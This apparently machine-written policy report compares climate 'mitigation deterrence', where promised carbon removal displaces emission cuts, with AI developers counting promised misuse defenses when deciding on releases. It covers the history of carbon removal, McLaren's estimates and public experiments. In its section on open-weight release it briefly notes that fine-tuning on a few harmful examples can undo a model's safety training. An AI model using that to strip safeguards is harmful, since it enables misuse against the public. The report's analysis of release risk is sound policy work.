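# Mitigation deterrence and AI release: when should promised misuse defenses count?

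## What mitigation deterrence is and why it matters for AI release

Mitigation deterrence is a climate policy term for the possibility that governments and companies will cut emissions less, or later, because another way of dealing with climate change has been introduced or merely considered. Much of the recent research is about carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it. A government that expects cheap removal in 2050 has a reason to cut emissions less in 2026. If the removal never arrives, the extra carbon dioxide stays in the air.

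Some decisions to release AI models follow the same pattern. A developer may offer the public a model that could help an attacker break into computer systems, and consider this acceptable partly because it expects software vendors to patch faster soon. In both cases an actor takes a risk today because it expects someone, usually someone else, to repair or block the harm later. Anyone who makes or reviews a release decision has to decide how much weight to give expected defenses that don't work yet.

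Coal gives a small and rather absurd example. For years, according to the British think tank Green Alliance (2020), new coal plants won approval on condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready", the idea being that their future emissions would be zero. To qualify, a plant needed some space for capture equipment once the technology became available. In practice it had a car park. (Capture at a chimney stops carbon dioxide from getting out, whereas removal takes it back from the air, but the bargain is the same: the plant now, the remedy later.)

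### The climate terms

Mitigation mostly means cutting emissions by burning less coal, oil and gas and releasing less of the other gases that warm the planet. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the 2026 edition of the *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report defines carbon removal as human activities that capture carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and store it durably underground, on land, in the ocean or in products. This excludes what forests and seas absorb without human help. Removal runs at 2.2 billion tonnes a year in 2026 and would have to reach 8.75 billion by 2050 for the world to have a chance of meeting the 1.5°C target by 2100. The Smith School's *Carbon dioxide removal will need to scale faster than solar* (2026) reports that national pledges fall more than 5 billion tonnes a year short of what pathways to that target need by 2050.

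*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Geden, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) describes carbon removal as necessary alongside rapid and deep emission reductions, rather than as a replacement for them.

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. The central estimate for 1.5°C was 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, about three years of emissions at the current rate, according to the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*. Counting carbon removal planned for later in the century makes the budget look larger, which can tempt a country to plan to exceed the limit and return below it later.

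Net zero is the state in which removals balance whatever emissions remain. As Markusson et al. point out in *Beyond doing both*, net zero became the dominant frame after the 2015 Paris Agreement, which made removal a necessary part of climate policy because nobody can eliminate all greenhouse gas emissions. Net zero also put cuts and removals into a single sum, where more of one can make up for less of the other.

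Researchers do much of this arithmetic with integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, the energy system and the climate used to search for the cheapest path to a climate target. The result depends on which technologies the modelers assume will exist, at what price, and how heavily they discount costs that fall decades away. A steep discount makes removing a tonne in 2070 look cheap compared with cutting a tonne now. Most of the modeling behind the 1.5°C ambition assumed that greenhouse gas removal (GGR) would be available, and did so "not very transparently", according to *Mitigation deterrence effects of GGRs*, a briefing by the AMDEG project's research team at Lancaster University.

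Some of the scientists behind the idea say they saw the danger. Obersteiner, who now directs Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, says in the institute's *Scientists who popularized carbon capture have warning about it* that they stressed future removal should "never be used as an excuse to delay emission reductions".

### The definition, and two ideas that resemble it

In 2018, Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, three members of the Lancaster team, formally defined mitigation deterrence as the prospect that mitigation will be reduced or delayed because of "the introduction or consideration of another climate intervention". The team compares it to eating an extra doughnut after a healthy run.

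Because the definition includes "consideration", deterrence can occur without anyone building anything; a line in a model or a speech may be enough. The definition doesn't require intent either. It covers a lobbyist who uses removal as a pretext, and also an unplanned drift made up of choices that each looked sensible. The word "prospect" allows that people may foresee the effect and prevent it.

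Deterrence is also not harmful by definition. If removal arrived on time, worked as well as the cuts it displaced and had no worse side effects, the swap might do no damage. Harm comes when the substitute is late, fails or causes problems of its own, which is roughly how the AMDEG project arrives at its three types (substitution and failure, rebound, and imagined offset). The team expects deterrence to be more likely when decision makers see two measures as interchangeable, which is more likely when the goal is narrow, such as one measured only in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

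Writers on climate often call this moral hazard, a term borrowed loosely from insurance. *LawAI Research Notes I* describes the classic effect, in which liability insurance shares a loss, harm costs the policyholder less at the margin, and care can drop or shift. But an insurer has signed a contract and collected a premium, and it normally pays. With mitigation deterrence there may be no contract, the party that relaxes is often not the party that suffers, and the industry expected to act as insurer may not exist yet.

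A closer concept is risk compensation, the tendency to behave more dangerously once something has made an activity safer. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the standard example from the economist Sam Peltzman, that drivers largely made up for safer cars by driving more dangerously. It is unclear how general this effect is. A 2000 review by Hedlund, summarized in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found it in some settings and not in others, depending on how visible the safety measure was, how much people thought it did, whether they had a motive to change their behavior, and how much control they had over the situation.

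The two ideas differ in timing. The driver who speeds up is already wearing a seat belt, whereas mitigation deterrence is a response to protection that has only been promised.

A toy model from *Notes on risk compensation* shows why this matters. An AI lab chooses a level of capability $C$, given an amount of safety work $S$ that others have already done. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$, so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. If things go well the lab gets a benefit of $C + k$, where $k$ measures how much better the lab thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab picks the $C$ that maximizes

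$$e^{-C/S}(C + k),$$

which works out at $C = S - k$. Suppose $k = 0$. Then the lab sets $C = S$, and the chance of survival is $e^{-1}$, about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. The lab spends the whole gain on capability. If $k$ is positive (and $S$ exceeds it), extra safety work actually lowers the chance of survival.

Now suppose the safety work is only promised. With $k = 0$ still, the lab expects $S = 2$ and sets $C = 2$, but only half the work is delivered, so $S = 1$. The chance of survival is $e^{-2}$, about 14%. Had the lab known how much work would be delivered, it would have set $C = 1$ and kept the chance at 37%. The numbers are only illustrative, but their ordering matters. In this case, compensating for a real defense cancels its benefit, while relying on a defense that fails to appear leaves everyone worse off than if nobody had promised it.

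The post does not claim that this describes actual labs, and it leaves open whether the effect is large or small for AI. One reply raises the model's weakest point, which is that compensation can occur only if there is some restraint for it to erode.

A lab that is already going as fast as it can has no restraint to relax. The author largely agrees that this describes labs today, but thinks there is a good chance that it will change as systems become more dangerous.

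### Releasing an AI capability

A capability release makes an AI model with a given ability available to outsiders. The developer can offer the model as a hosted service, keeping it on computers the developer controls, or let people download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training and needs to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes a range of options, from models that no outsider can access, through chat applications, programming interfaces and open-weight models, to models published with their training data and code.

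A promised defense depends most on what the developer can still do after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls available to a developer who hosts a model: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, cutting off abusers, updating the safeguards, and shutting the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy.

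No one can recall the copies either. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated actor can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection, since training it on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training.

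If a defense is delayed by a year, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw the model or tighten access to it. That does not undo everything, since attackers still know about any software flaws they have already found, but it stops the exposure from growing. A developer who has published the model's weights can do neither and has to wait for the defense.

### Changing the AI, or changing the world around it

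*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of such defenses. It breaks the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Measures that act on development or spread, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or restricting who gets access, are "capability-modifying". Measures that act on the later steps are adaptation, which reduces the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread.

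Adaptation comes in three kinds. The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to their targets. A company can make the names and contact details of its staff harder to find (avoidance). It can train employees to spot the emails and give very few of them access to sensitive files (defense). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief can't be sure which ones are real (remedy). A "misuse defense" is any such measure directed at attacks that use AI. A promised defense is one that somebody has planned, announced or assumed, but that does not yet work when the developer decides on release. Credit is the amount by which the developer lowers its estimate of risk in that decision because of a defense.

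Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation because they expect control over the models to weaken. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, regulators would have to oversee ever smaller developers. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones.

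They draw the climate parallel themselves in a footnote. Capability modification corresponds to climate mitigation, which tackles a risk at its source, and adaptation to AI corresponds to climate adaptation. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay, gives flood defenses as its example of climate adaptation. This parallel differs slightly from the one with carbon removal, because a flood wall takes no carbon out of the air, just as a better spam filter takes no capability away from anyone. But the 2018 definition covers any other climate intervention, and people worried that adaptation would weaken the will to cut emissions before they had the same worry about removal.

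"Holding fixed" is sensible in a definition but may not describe how people decide. Deterrence is possible because the prospect of adaptation can itself change what developers release. Bernardi and colleagues even count this among the attractions of adaptation. Their argument, that a society that adapts can enjoy more of the benefits of open models with less of the harm, is a good one once the adaptation has happened.

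A serious objection to dwelling on mitigation deterrence is that suspicion of promised defenses could leave those defenses underfunded. Al Gore dismissed faith in climate adaptation in 1992 as "a kind of laziness", though he had changed his mind by 2008. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate practitioner argues that treating adaptation as surrender left it late and underfunded in many of the places that needed it most, and urges people in AI safety not to repeat the mistake. But a government can pay for DNA screening today and still refuse to count it in a release decision until it works. The AMDEG project takes much the same position on carbon removal, which it wants to see pursued.

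The issue is practical in 2026. In the framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Beijing-based group Concordia AI wrote with the model developer Z.AI, a release crosses the risk threshold when the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the settings where it will run together exceed what society can absorb. The same model can therefore fall above or below the threshold, depending on society's resilience "at the time of release". If reviewers hold to that wording, they cannot count defenses that have only been promised.

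In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prefer investment in resilience to restrictions on what companies may release. They argue that restrictions provide a few months at most before others catch up. Helen Toner calls a similar interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government's record on resilience has been underwhelming, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. They oppose restrictions partly because they think restrictions would fail, but the safety of their alternative depends on work that governments have mostly not yet done.

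Earlier writing on AI discusses a related problem, but for safety measures that take effect rather than ones that are only promised. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which small safety improvements can encourage recklessness among companies that were already somewhat careful. *AI Safety* (2024) goes further and expresses doubt that safety measures reduce overall harm in expectation. No published work appears to apply mitigation deterrence to defenses against AI misuse, so the comparison is this report's own. Evidence that carbon removal has delayed emission cuts does not show that any AI developer has relaxed its precautions.

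## How expected carbon removal displaced emission cuts

Before carbon removal, climate negotiators had already counted on other technologies that nobody had built yet. In 2020, McLaren and Markusson, two of the Lancaster researchers who had defined mitigation deterrence, published *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*. The paper divides the history of climate targets since about 1990 into five phases, each with a new way of stating the goal, new modeling methods and a new technological promise.

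### Five targets and their promises

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would avoid dangerous climate change, but did not set that level. The first models to combine climate and the economy were crude, and the remedies under discussion were broad: more efficient use of energy, bigger forests to absorb carbon, and a revival of nuclear power. Britain placed a "non-fossil-fuel obligation" on its electricity companies, partly to support new reactors. High costs and public concern stalled the revival, and Britain completed only one more nuclear plant.

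After the Kyoto summit of 1997, the debate focused on what percentage to cut emissions by, and by what year. The hopes of this period were energy efficiency, switching from coal to cleaner fuels, and carbon capture and storage, which supporters promised would cut a fossil-fuel power station's emissions by up to 90%. Efficiency and fuel switching did happen, though less than people had hoped, while capture hardly got beyond research facilities. Capture was still included in the models, and *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* (McLaren, 2020) explains the effect. In the simulations, continuing to build coal and gas plants and fitting them with capture equipment later cost less than closing them. The algorithms therefore selected capture, and simulated emissions fell more slowly in the near term.

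By the Copenhagen summit of 2009, much of the debate was about the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Several countries framed their proposals around 450 parts per million, while some campaigners wanted 350. The new promise was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Plants take in carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and equipment captures the gas for burial, so in principle the station produces electricity while removing carbon from the air. BECCS was still almost entirely theoretical, but modelers already had both bioenergy and carbon capture in their models, so combining them took little work.

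Cumulative carbon budgets became prominent around the Durban and Doha meetings of 2011 and 2012, and they suited carbon removal well. Under a budget that fixes how many tonnes the world can emit over the whole century, a tonne removed in 2070 counts for as much as a tonne not emitted now, whereas it would not help a country meet a promise to cut its emissions by a fifth by 2020.

Since the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments have mostly stated the goal as a temperature. Modelers relied even more heavily on removal to reach 1.5°C, and began including other methods, such as direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide out of the air. McLaren and Markusson expect the next promise to be solar geoengineering, which would lower the temperature directly by reflecting sunlight.

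They worry about how each technology's role changed once it was in the models. Each entered as an option that would make the target cheaper to meet. Emission cuts then fell behind, and the target could no longer be met without the technology. The same has happened with carbon removal. Scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C in the next decade, so countries can now meet that target only by removing enough carbon to bring the temperature back down. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* describes this as meeting the target "from above".

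McLaren and Markusson acknowledge that this is a fairly loose interpretation of history. The phases overlap and the national examples are mostly British. In Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet*, they go further and state flatly that technological promises have delayed climate action for forty years. That is hard to establish from the history, because the promises and slow emission cuts occurred together and nobody knows how fast governments would have cut emissions without the promises. They call the promised remedies "technologies of prevarication", but allow that a modeler may make the promise in good faith.

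### How a model swaps an early cut for a late removal

The swap is much easier to see inside the models, because a modeler can run the same model with removal and without it.

The main cause is the discounting of later costs. A cost *C* that falls *t* years from now, at a discount rate *r*, enters the model's total as

$$\text{present cost} = \frac{C}{(1+r)^t}$$

In an invented example, avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2026 costs $100, and the modeler expects that removing a tonne in 2070 will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5%, the removal has a present cost of about $23, so the cheapest plan is to emit the tonne now and remove it 44 years later. At 2%, the present cost is about $84, and removal is still cheaper. The early cut becomes cheaper only when the rate drops below roughly 1.6%.

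The result also depends on how sure the modeler is that the removal will happen. *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) points out that many models assume perfect knowledge of future technologies. In the example, the $200 removal in 2070 is then certain, so the model includes no early cuts as a hedge against the removal never happening. A plan that replaces early cuts with later removal can stay within the carbon budget on paper, just as a plan that keeps those cuts can, and it costs less.

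McLaren (2020), in *Climatic Change*, gives an example from a 2017 study of the European Union by Rodriguez and colleagues. The target was an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. Without BECCS, the electricity sector had to cut its emissions by 97.5%. With BECCS, the sector removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted, taking its emissions to 152% below their 1990 level, so the other sectors could cut less. The cut in buildings shrank from 87% to 36% and the cut in industry from 78% to 65%, while transport cut far less than the 61% it would otherwise have cut.

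BECCS removed about 0.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in this scenario, but it displaced almost 0.7 billion tonnes of emission cuts in buildings, industry and transport. So almost 90% of the removal replaced cuts rather than adding to them.

If BECCS works, Europe meets the same target for less money, but if it fails, Europe is left with uninsulated buildings and an unconverted car industry, which both take decades to change. McLaren calls this lock-in. Modelers can limit how much expected removal replaces emission cuts by keeping the simulated temperature from exceeding the target, even temporarily, because later removal then has less warming to reverse. McLaren favors this, but notes that it might bring removal forward and make its side effects worse.

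According to Geden and colleagues, emission cuts supply at least 80% of the effort needed to reach net zero carbon dioxide across cost-effective scenarios compatible with the Paris Agreement, and carbon removal supplies the rest. The problem is how much of that removal replaces cuts that would otherwise have been made, and when those cuts would have happened.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2016

Climate scientists noticed the dependence early. In *Betting on negative emissions*, Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014) reviewed the scenarios gathered for the fifth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate. Of the 116 scenarios consistent with staying below 2°C, 101 needed net negative emissions in the second half of the century, meaning that the world as a whole would remove more carbon dioxide than it emitted. Some scenarios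 had bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) removing 1,000 billion tonnes or more by 2100. The remaining budget for 2°C was at most 1,200 billion tonnes, so assuming this much removal nearly doubled what humanity could emit.

Fuss and colleagues warned that BECCS "might become a dangerous distraction". They didn't know whether there was enough land and safe storage for it, what it would cost, or whether the public would accept it. They were also unsure how the oceans and forests, which absorb much of the carbon dioxide people emit, would respond. After several decades of removal, they could start releasing some of it, and the world would then need still more removal.

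They did not think anyone was in a position to discard removal, and the same article contains much of the case for it. Pathways without negative emissions were all substantially more expensive, and some emissions from farming, industry and transport are very hard to eliminate. They wanted urgent research on how safe it was to rely on removal.

Two years later, Anderson and Peters were much blunter. They looked at 76 scenarios with a likely chance of staying below 2°C and found that in many of them the planned removal was about as large as the entire remaining carbon budget. The crops needed for this removal would typically cover one to two times the area of India, yet only one large-scale demonstration plant existed.

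They were also disturbed that climate policy discussions hardly mentioned any of this. In the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, Anderson adds that many decision makers, campaign groups and even academics did not understand how far the models depended on unproven technology. A minister who read that 2°C was still achievable had no way of knowing that this depended on an industry that didn't exist removing a few hundred billion tonnes of carbon.

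Anderson and Peters's main argument is about the risk of countries cutting emissions less in the near term because they expect carbon removal later. If removal arrives as planned, the temperature overshoots the Paris goals a little, for a while. If it fails, the world heads for something like the 4°C of warming that people feared before the agreement, and the communities that suffer most are poor ones that emitted little. Anderson and Peters therefore described negative emissions as "not an insurance policy, but rather an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They still supported research and possibly deployment, but wrote that governments should plan their emission cuts on the premise that removal will not work at scale.

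Critics replied in *Science* that talk of a gamble would sideline potentially important technologies. Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to the trouble with negative emissions* reproduces the exchange. Their objection seems fair as a complaint about tone, but the original paper's recommendation left room for the technologies.

Anderson's own figures pose a harder problem for Anderson and Peters. Anderson estimated in 2016 that, without negative emissions, holding warming to 1.5°C would require the whole world economy to decarbonize within a decade. A government that strictly followed their advice would have had to plan for that or admit that 1.5°C was out of reach.

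### Three ways for a promise to add carbon

The warnings included no estimate of how much extra carbon dioxide the promise of removal could cause. McLaren tried to make one, and began by separating three ways the promise could have this effect.

He illustrates one of them with volunteers who plant trees that should store 100 tonnes of carbon. The same example can illustrate all three.

**Substitution and failure.** Suppose a company planned to cut its emissions by 100 tonnes, but drops the cut and relies on planting trees to absorb the same amount. If the forest then burns down, the air holds 100 tonnes more than it would have under the original plan. This increase requires both the dropped cut and the fire. If the company had made its cut anyway, the fire would only have released the extra carbon the trees had absorbed, and if the trees had survived, they would have made up for the missing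 cut.

Carbon removal can fail in many ways besides fire. A technique may never become viable, it may capture less than its developers expected, or the captured carbon may leak from pipelines and storage. Someone may also turn the carbon into fuel, which puts it back in the air within months. Whatever the cause, the damage from substitution and failure cannot exceed the amount promised, which is 100 tonnes in this example.

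**Rebound** occurs when a carbon removal project causes new emissions. For example, if trees are planted on farmland, a farmer may clear woodland elsewhere to replace the lost fields, which releases carbon. The amount of removal promised doesn't limit these emissions, so a badly designed project can add more carbon to the atmosphere than it removes.

**Imagined offset.** McLaren uses the tree-planting example to illustrate this case. The volunteers who planted the trees, the organizers of the event and the landowner each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. A fourth party may buy carbon credits for the trees to justify emitting another 100 tonnes. At most one of these claims can be valid. If all four parties act on their claims, they emit 400 tonnes while the trees store 100, a net increase of 300 tonnes even if every tree is healthy.

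Each of the four acted reasonably, given what they could see. The error appears only when someone adds up the claims, and nobody does this for an imagined offset, because no plan formally assigns the trees to anyone's emissions. The problem is worse when the trees are only promised, since any number of people can rely on the same promise without interfering with one another. Several AI developers could likewise rely on the same future program for patching software, each assuming that it will cover their own release.

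The types can also combine. If all four parties emit their 100 tonnes and the forest then burns, the excess is 400.

### Where the numbers come from

McLaren's estimates give the carbon "at risk" from 2020 to 2100, in billions of tonnes of carbon rather than carbon dioxide. Multiplying by about 3.7 converts them for comparison with the carbon dioxide figures elsewhere.

| | Low case | Central case | High case |
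|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 50 | 156 | 229 |
| Rebound | 25 | 71 | 134 |
| Imagined offset | 297 | 216 | 182 |
| Total (rounded in the original) | 371 | 444 | 545 |

The row for imagined offsets is deliberately in reverse order. The more emission cuts that have already been replaced with removal in a formal plan, the fewer are left for people to drop informally, so the loss from imagined offsets is smaller.

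McLaren's estimate for substitution and failure starts with the amount of carbon removal in modelled scenarios. In the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, scenarios with little or no overshoot used 71 to 281 billion tonnes of removal by 2100. McLaren assumes that 70% of this replaces emission cuts, which gives 50 to 197 billion tonnes. A later model comparison by Realmonte and colleagues, which included direct air capture as well as BECCS, found 164 to 327 billion tonnes of removal, and 70% of that is 115 to 229 billion. The published range of 50 to 229 billion tonnes runs from the low end of the first estimate to the high end of the second.

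The 70% is a central figure from two methods. One compares the typical scenario in the IPCC report with scenarios that have extremely deep emission cuts, for instance from using far less energy. These scenarios need less removal, and the difference indicates how much removal replaced cuts that were possible. The other method uses older studies that ran the same model with and without removal, and measures how much smaller the cuts were with it. Estimates vary considerably. One set of low-energy scenarios gives a share anywhere from 35% to 84%, and McLaren calculates that this would widen the range to between 25 and 235 billion tonnes.

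The estimate for rebounds covers only two side effects. The first is that oil companies can pump captured carbon dioxide into old fields to force out more oil. Each extra barrel stores about 82 kilograms of carbon underground but leads to emissions of 117 to 155 kilograms, more than it stores. McLaren puts the damage across the world's suitable fields at 25 to 79 billion tonnes. The second is the clearing of land to replace fields that now grow energy crops. If this cancels 10 to 20% of what BECCS captures, it adds as much as 55 billion tonnes. The two effects total 25 to 134 billion tonnes.

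Imagined offsets are the hardest to estimate because they appear in nobody's plan, so McLaren uses price as a proxy. Advocates of removal often suggest that it could cost less than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Anyone facing a more expensive cut has a motive to wait for removal, so he treats cuts above that price as at risk. These cuts total about 543 billion tonnes of carbon, measured against a scenario of fairly high emissions. He subtracts the 80 to 176 billion tonnes that the world may still emit under a 1.5°C budget, which nobody has to cut, and the 71 to 281 billion tonnes that removal would take care of, which he has already covered under substitution. That leaves 182 to 297 billion tonnes.

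The $100 figure is the price used to promote carbon removal, so it is the right one for judging who will be tempted to delay emission cuts, but it is a poor guide to what removal costs. In 2026, Geden and colleagues found expected costs from under $10 to over $1,000 a tonne, with upper estimates above $200 for most methods.

To convert carbon into temperature, McLaren multiplies the totals by the IPCC's estimates of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon. The middle estimate, 1.65°C, gives 0.6 to 0.9°C of extra warming. The often quoted figure of up to 1.4°C uses the highest total, 545 billion tonnes, and the highest warming estimate, 2.57°C. In that case, a world thought to be on course for 1.5°C of warming would reach 2.9°C.

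McLaren presents this as a "plausible worst case", not a measurement of what has happened, and it requires several assumptions to hold together. It assumes that removal fails completely while governments go on believing in it for most of the century, and that everyone postpones cuts costing more than $100 a tonne. It also assumes that the promise of removal brings no benefits, although McLaren accepts that hope of meeting a target might spur some governments to cut more, and that research on direct air capture might make it cheaper to capture carbon at factory chimneys. He concedes that all three types are unlikely to reach their maximum at once. He looks at the worst case because a country that learns in 2060 that removal has failed cannot go back and make the cuts it skipped in 2030. He cites fusion power as a precedent for complete failure, since it is still typically 30 to 50 years away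 after decades of research.

The three estimates don't deserve equal trust. The substitution estimate is based on model runs, and readers who disagree with its 70% share can use another. The estimate for imagined offsets assumes that every expensive emission cut could be displaced, though McLaren expects some governments and industries to be much less tempted than others. Yet this estimate supplies four-fifths of the total in the low case. Without it, the range would be 75 to 363 billion tonnes of carbon rather than 371 to 545. Even 75 billion tonnes of carbon is equivalent to about 275 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly twice the budget that remained for 1.5°C at the start of 2026.

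### What has arrived so far

Humanity removes 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide each year, an amount that has hardly changed since the mid-2010s. Conventional methods account for 99.9% of it, nearly all from planting and regrowing forests. The technologies that the models relied on contribute almost none. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all the newer methods together removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025. Biochar, a form of charcoal that farmers can mix into soil, accounted for 1.46 million tonnes, BECCS for 0.51 million tonnes, and direct air capture with storage for 1,500 tonnes.

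In the scenarios that Fuss and colleagues examined, BECCS removes 2 to 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2050. BECCS would have to grow almost 4,000-fold in 25 years to reach even the lower figure.

All of the BECCS in 2025 came from three ethanol plants in the United States, not from power stations like those in the models. Fermenting crops into ethanol gives off carbon dioxide, which the plants capture and pump underground. The largest plant, in Decatur, Illinois, stopped injecting in October 2024 after its operators detected fluid moving in the storage reservoir, and did not restart until September 2025. If it had run all year, BECCS would have removed about 0.8 million tonnes.

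Developers have also fallen far short of their own short-term plans. The first edition of the *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* assessment added up the facilities that companies had announced and projected that removal by the newer methods would grow from 1 million tonnes in 2022 to more than 11 million in 2025, but it reached only 2 million. A major reason was a single project by Summit Carbon Solutions, which intended to collect carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants in the Midwest and pipe it to North Dakota. The chemistry was not in doubt, but local people opposed the pipeline, and the company suspended construction until 2028. According to Smith and colleagues, removal in recent years has grown by about a fifth of what developers projected.

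Some of the side effects that McLaren worried about have also appeared on a small scale. Three facilities use captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil. Smith and colleagues exclude them from the official count of BECCS, but they take in 0.47 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as all the facilities in that count. Ethanol plants with capture look good if one counts only the emissions from capturing, compressing and burying the gas. If one counts the whole process, including the land, crops and ethanol production, some may emit 1.68 tonnes for every tonne they capture.

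Carbon removal could still succeed despite its poor record so far. In the most demanding scenarios of 2014, the world did not have to remove more than it emitted until around 2070, and new technologies often start slowly. The newer methods grew by 36% a year between 2020 and 2025, which Geden and colleagues compare with the growth of successful technologies such as solar energy. But the most ambitious 1.5°C scenarios require about 70 million tonnes a year from these methods in 2030, and the projects running or under construction would supply 8.4 million if they all worked as planned. To reach 70 million, the newer methods' output would have to double every year from 2025.

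## How strong the evidence of real delay is

Carbon removal has clearly arrived more slowly than its developers promised. It is much harder to tell whether those promises led anyone to cut emissions more slowly. Researchers have looked for this effect in computer models, in experiments on members of the public, and in the behavior of governments and companies.

There is little dispute that carbon removal replaces some emission cuts in models. Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021) report in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* that this happens often, both in the near term and later. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, a review of the debate by Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023), calls deterrence a commonly recognized feature of modeled pathways. In *Assessing Carbon Dioxide Removal Technologies Through Transitional Justice*, even Fulvi and Mintz-Woo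 (2025), who reject the moral hazard argument, quote the review's conclusion about removal in those pathways: "it is unequivocal that it also substitutes for reductions".

But the models calculate the cheapest path, whereas ministers have to consider elections, farmers and this year's budget, and few of them plan as far ahead as 2070. Model results can influence governments through scientists' advice, but they don't show what governments have done.

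Researchers disagree about whether deterrence exists outside the models. Carton and colleagues trace this disagreement to two ideas of what would count as evidence. Researchers who take an individualistic approach study how people respond to the prospect of carbon removal, while those who take a structural approach study the industries, markets and institutions in which removal develops.

Suppose an oil company persuades a government to let it keep a refinery open by promising to buy carbon removal later. A survey of voters would detect no deterrence, because no voter has changed their mind. A structural researcher would count the refinery as a case of deterrence, but a skeptic would ask how anyone knows that it would otherwise have closed. Carton and colleagues side with the structural researcher and want a broader notion of evidence, because they think the narrow one leaves out the politics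 and economics. They are not neutral, since one of them, Markusson, helped write the 2018 definition of mitigation deterrence, but they are right that the dispute is mainly about what counts as evidence.

### Experiments on the public

The most careful experiment concerns solar geoengineering rather than carbon removal. For *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) recruited 2,500 Americans for what they described as a study of current topics, and analyzed the 2,284 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read three short texts. All participants read the same texts on abortion and gene editing, but the third text was about solar geoengineering for one group, ordinary ways of cutting emissions for another, and racism for the rest.

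The disguise kept participants from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The group that read about cutting emissions let the researchers separate the effect of learning about geoengineering from the effect of just being reminded of climate change.

Participants could then give up to 30 pence of their earnings to one of three charities, one of which worked on climate change. They could also click on a climate petition, and they reported their support for a carbon tax and their intention to reduce their own emissions. Of those who had read about geoengineering, 15.4% gave to the climate charity, against 14.8% of those who had read about racism. The shares who clicked on the petition were 15.3% and 15.8%. Average support for a carbon tax, on a five-point scale, was 3.71 in the geoengineering group and 3.80 in the racism group. This difference in support was the closest result to deterrence,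 but it fell well short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen size. They could rule out a change of more than 5 percentage points in the share of people giving to the climate charity, and of more than 0.21 points in support for the tax. But only about 15% of participants gave to that charity, so a five-point drop, which the test does not rule out, would be a loss of a third of the donors. The estimated change in giving was a slight rise.

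Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, used a far larger and far less attentive sample. They placed advertisements for a big American environmental group in front of about 340,000 Facebook users and counted how many responded. In one campaign, in 2019, about 91,000 users with an interest in the environment saw an invitation to sign up for the group's newsletter. The baseline version was about cutting emissions. A second version described carbon removal and warned readers not to be distracted by it. A third presented removal as a way to limit climate change without cutting emissions, and asked for support in exploring it. (Two more versions dealt with solar geoengineering.)

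| Share of users who signed up | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Removal as a distraction from cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Removal instead of cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |

The drops among liberals and moderates are statistically significant and proportionally large, with sign-ups among moderates falling by more than half. Merk and Wagner write of this campaign that engagement with climate action "is crowded out", which fits poorly with the title of their paper.

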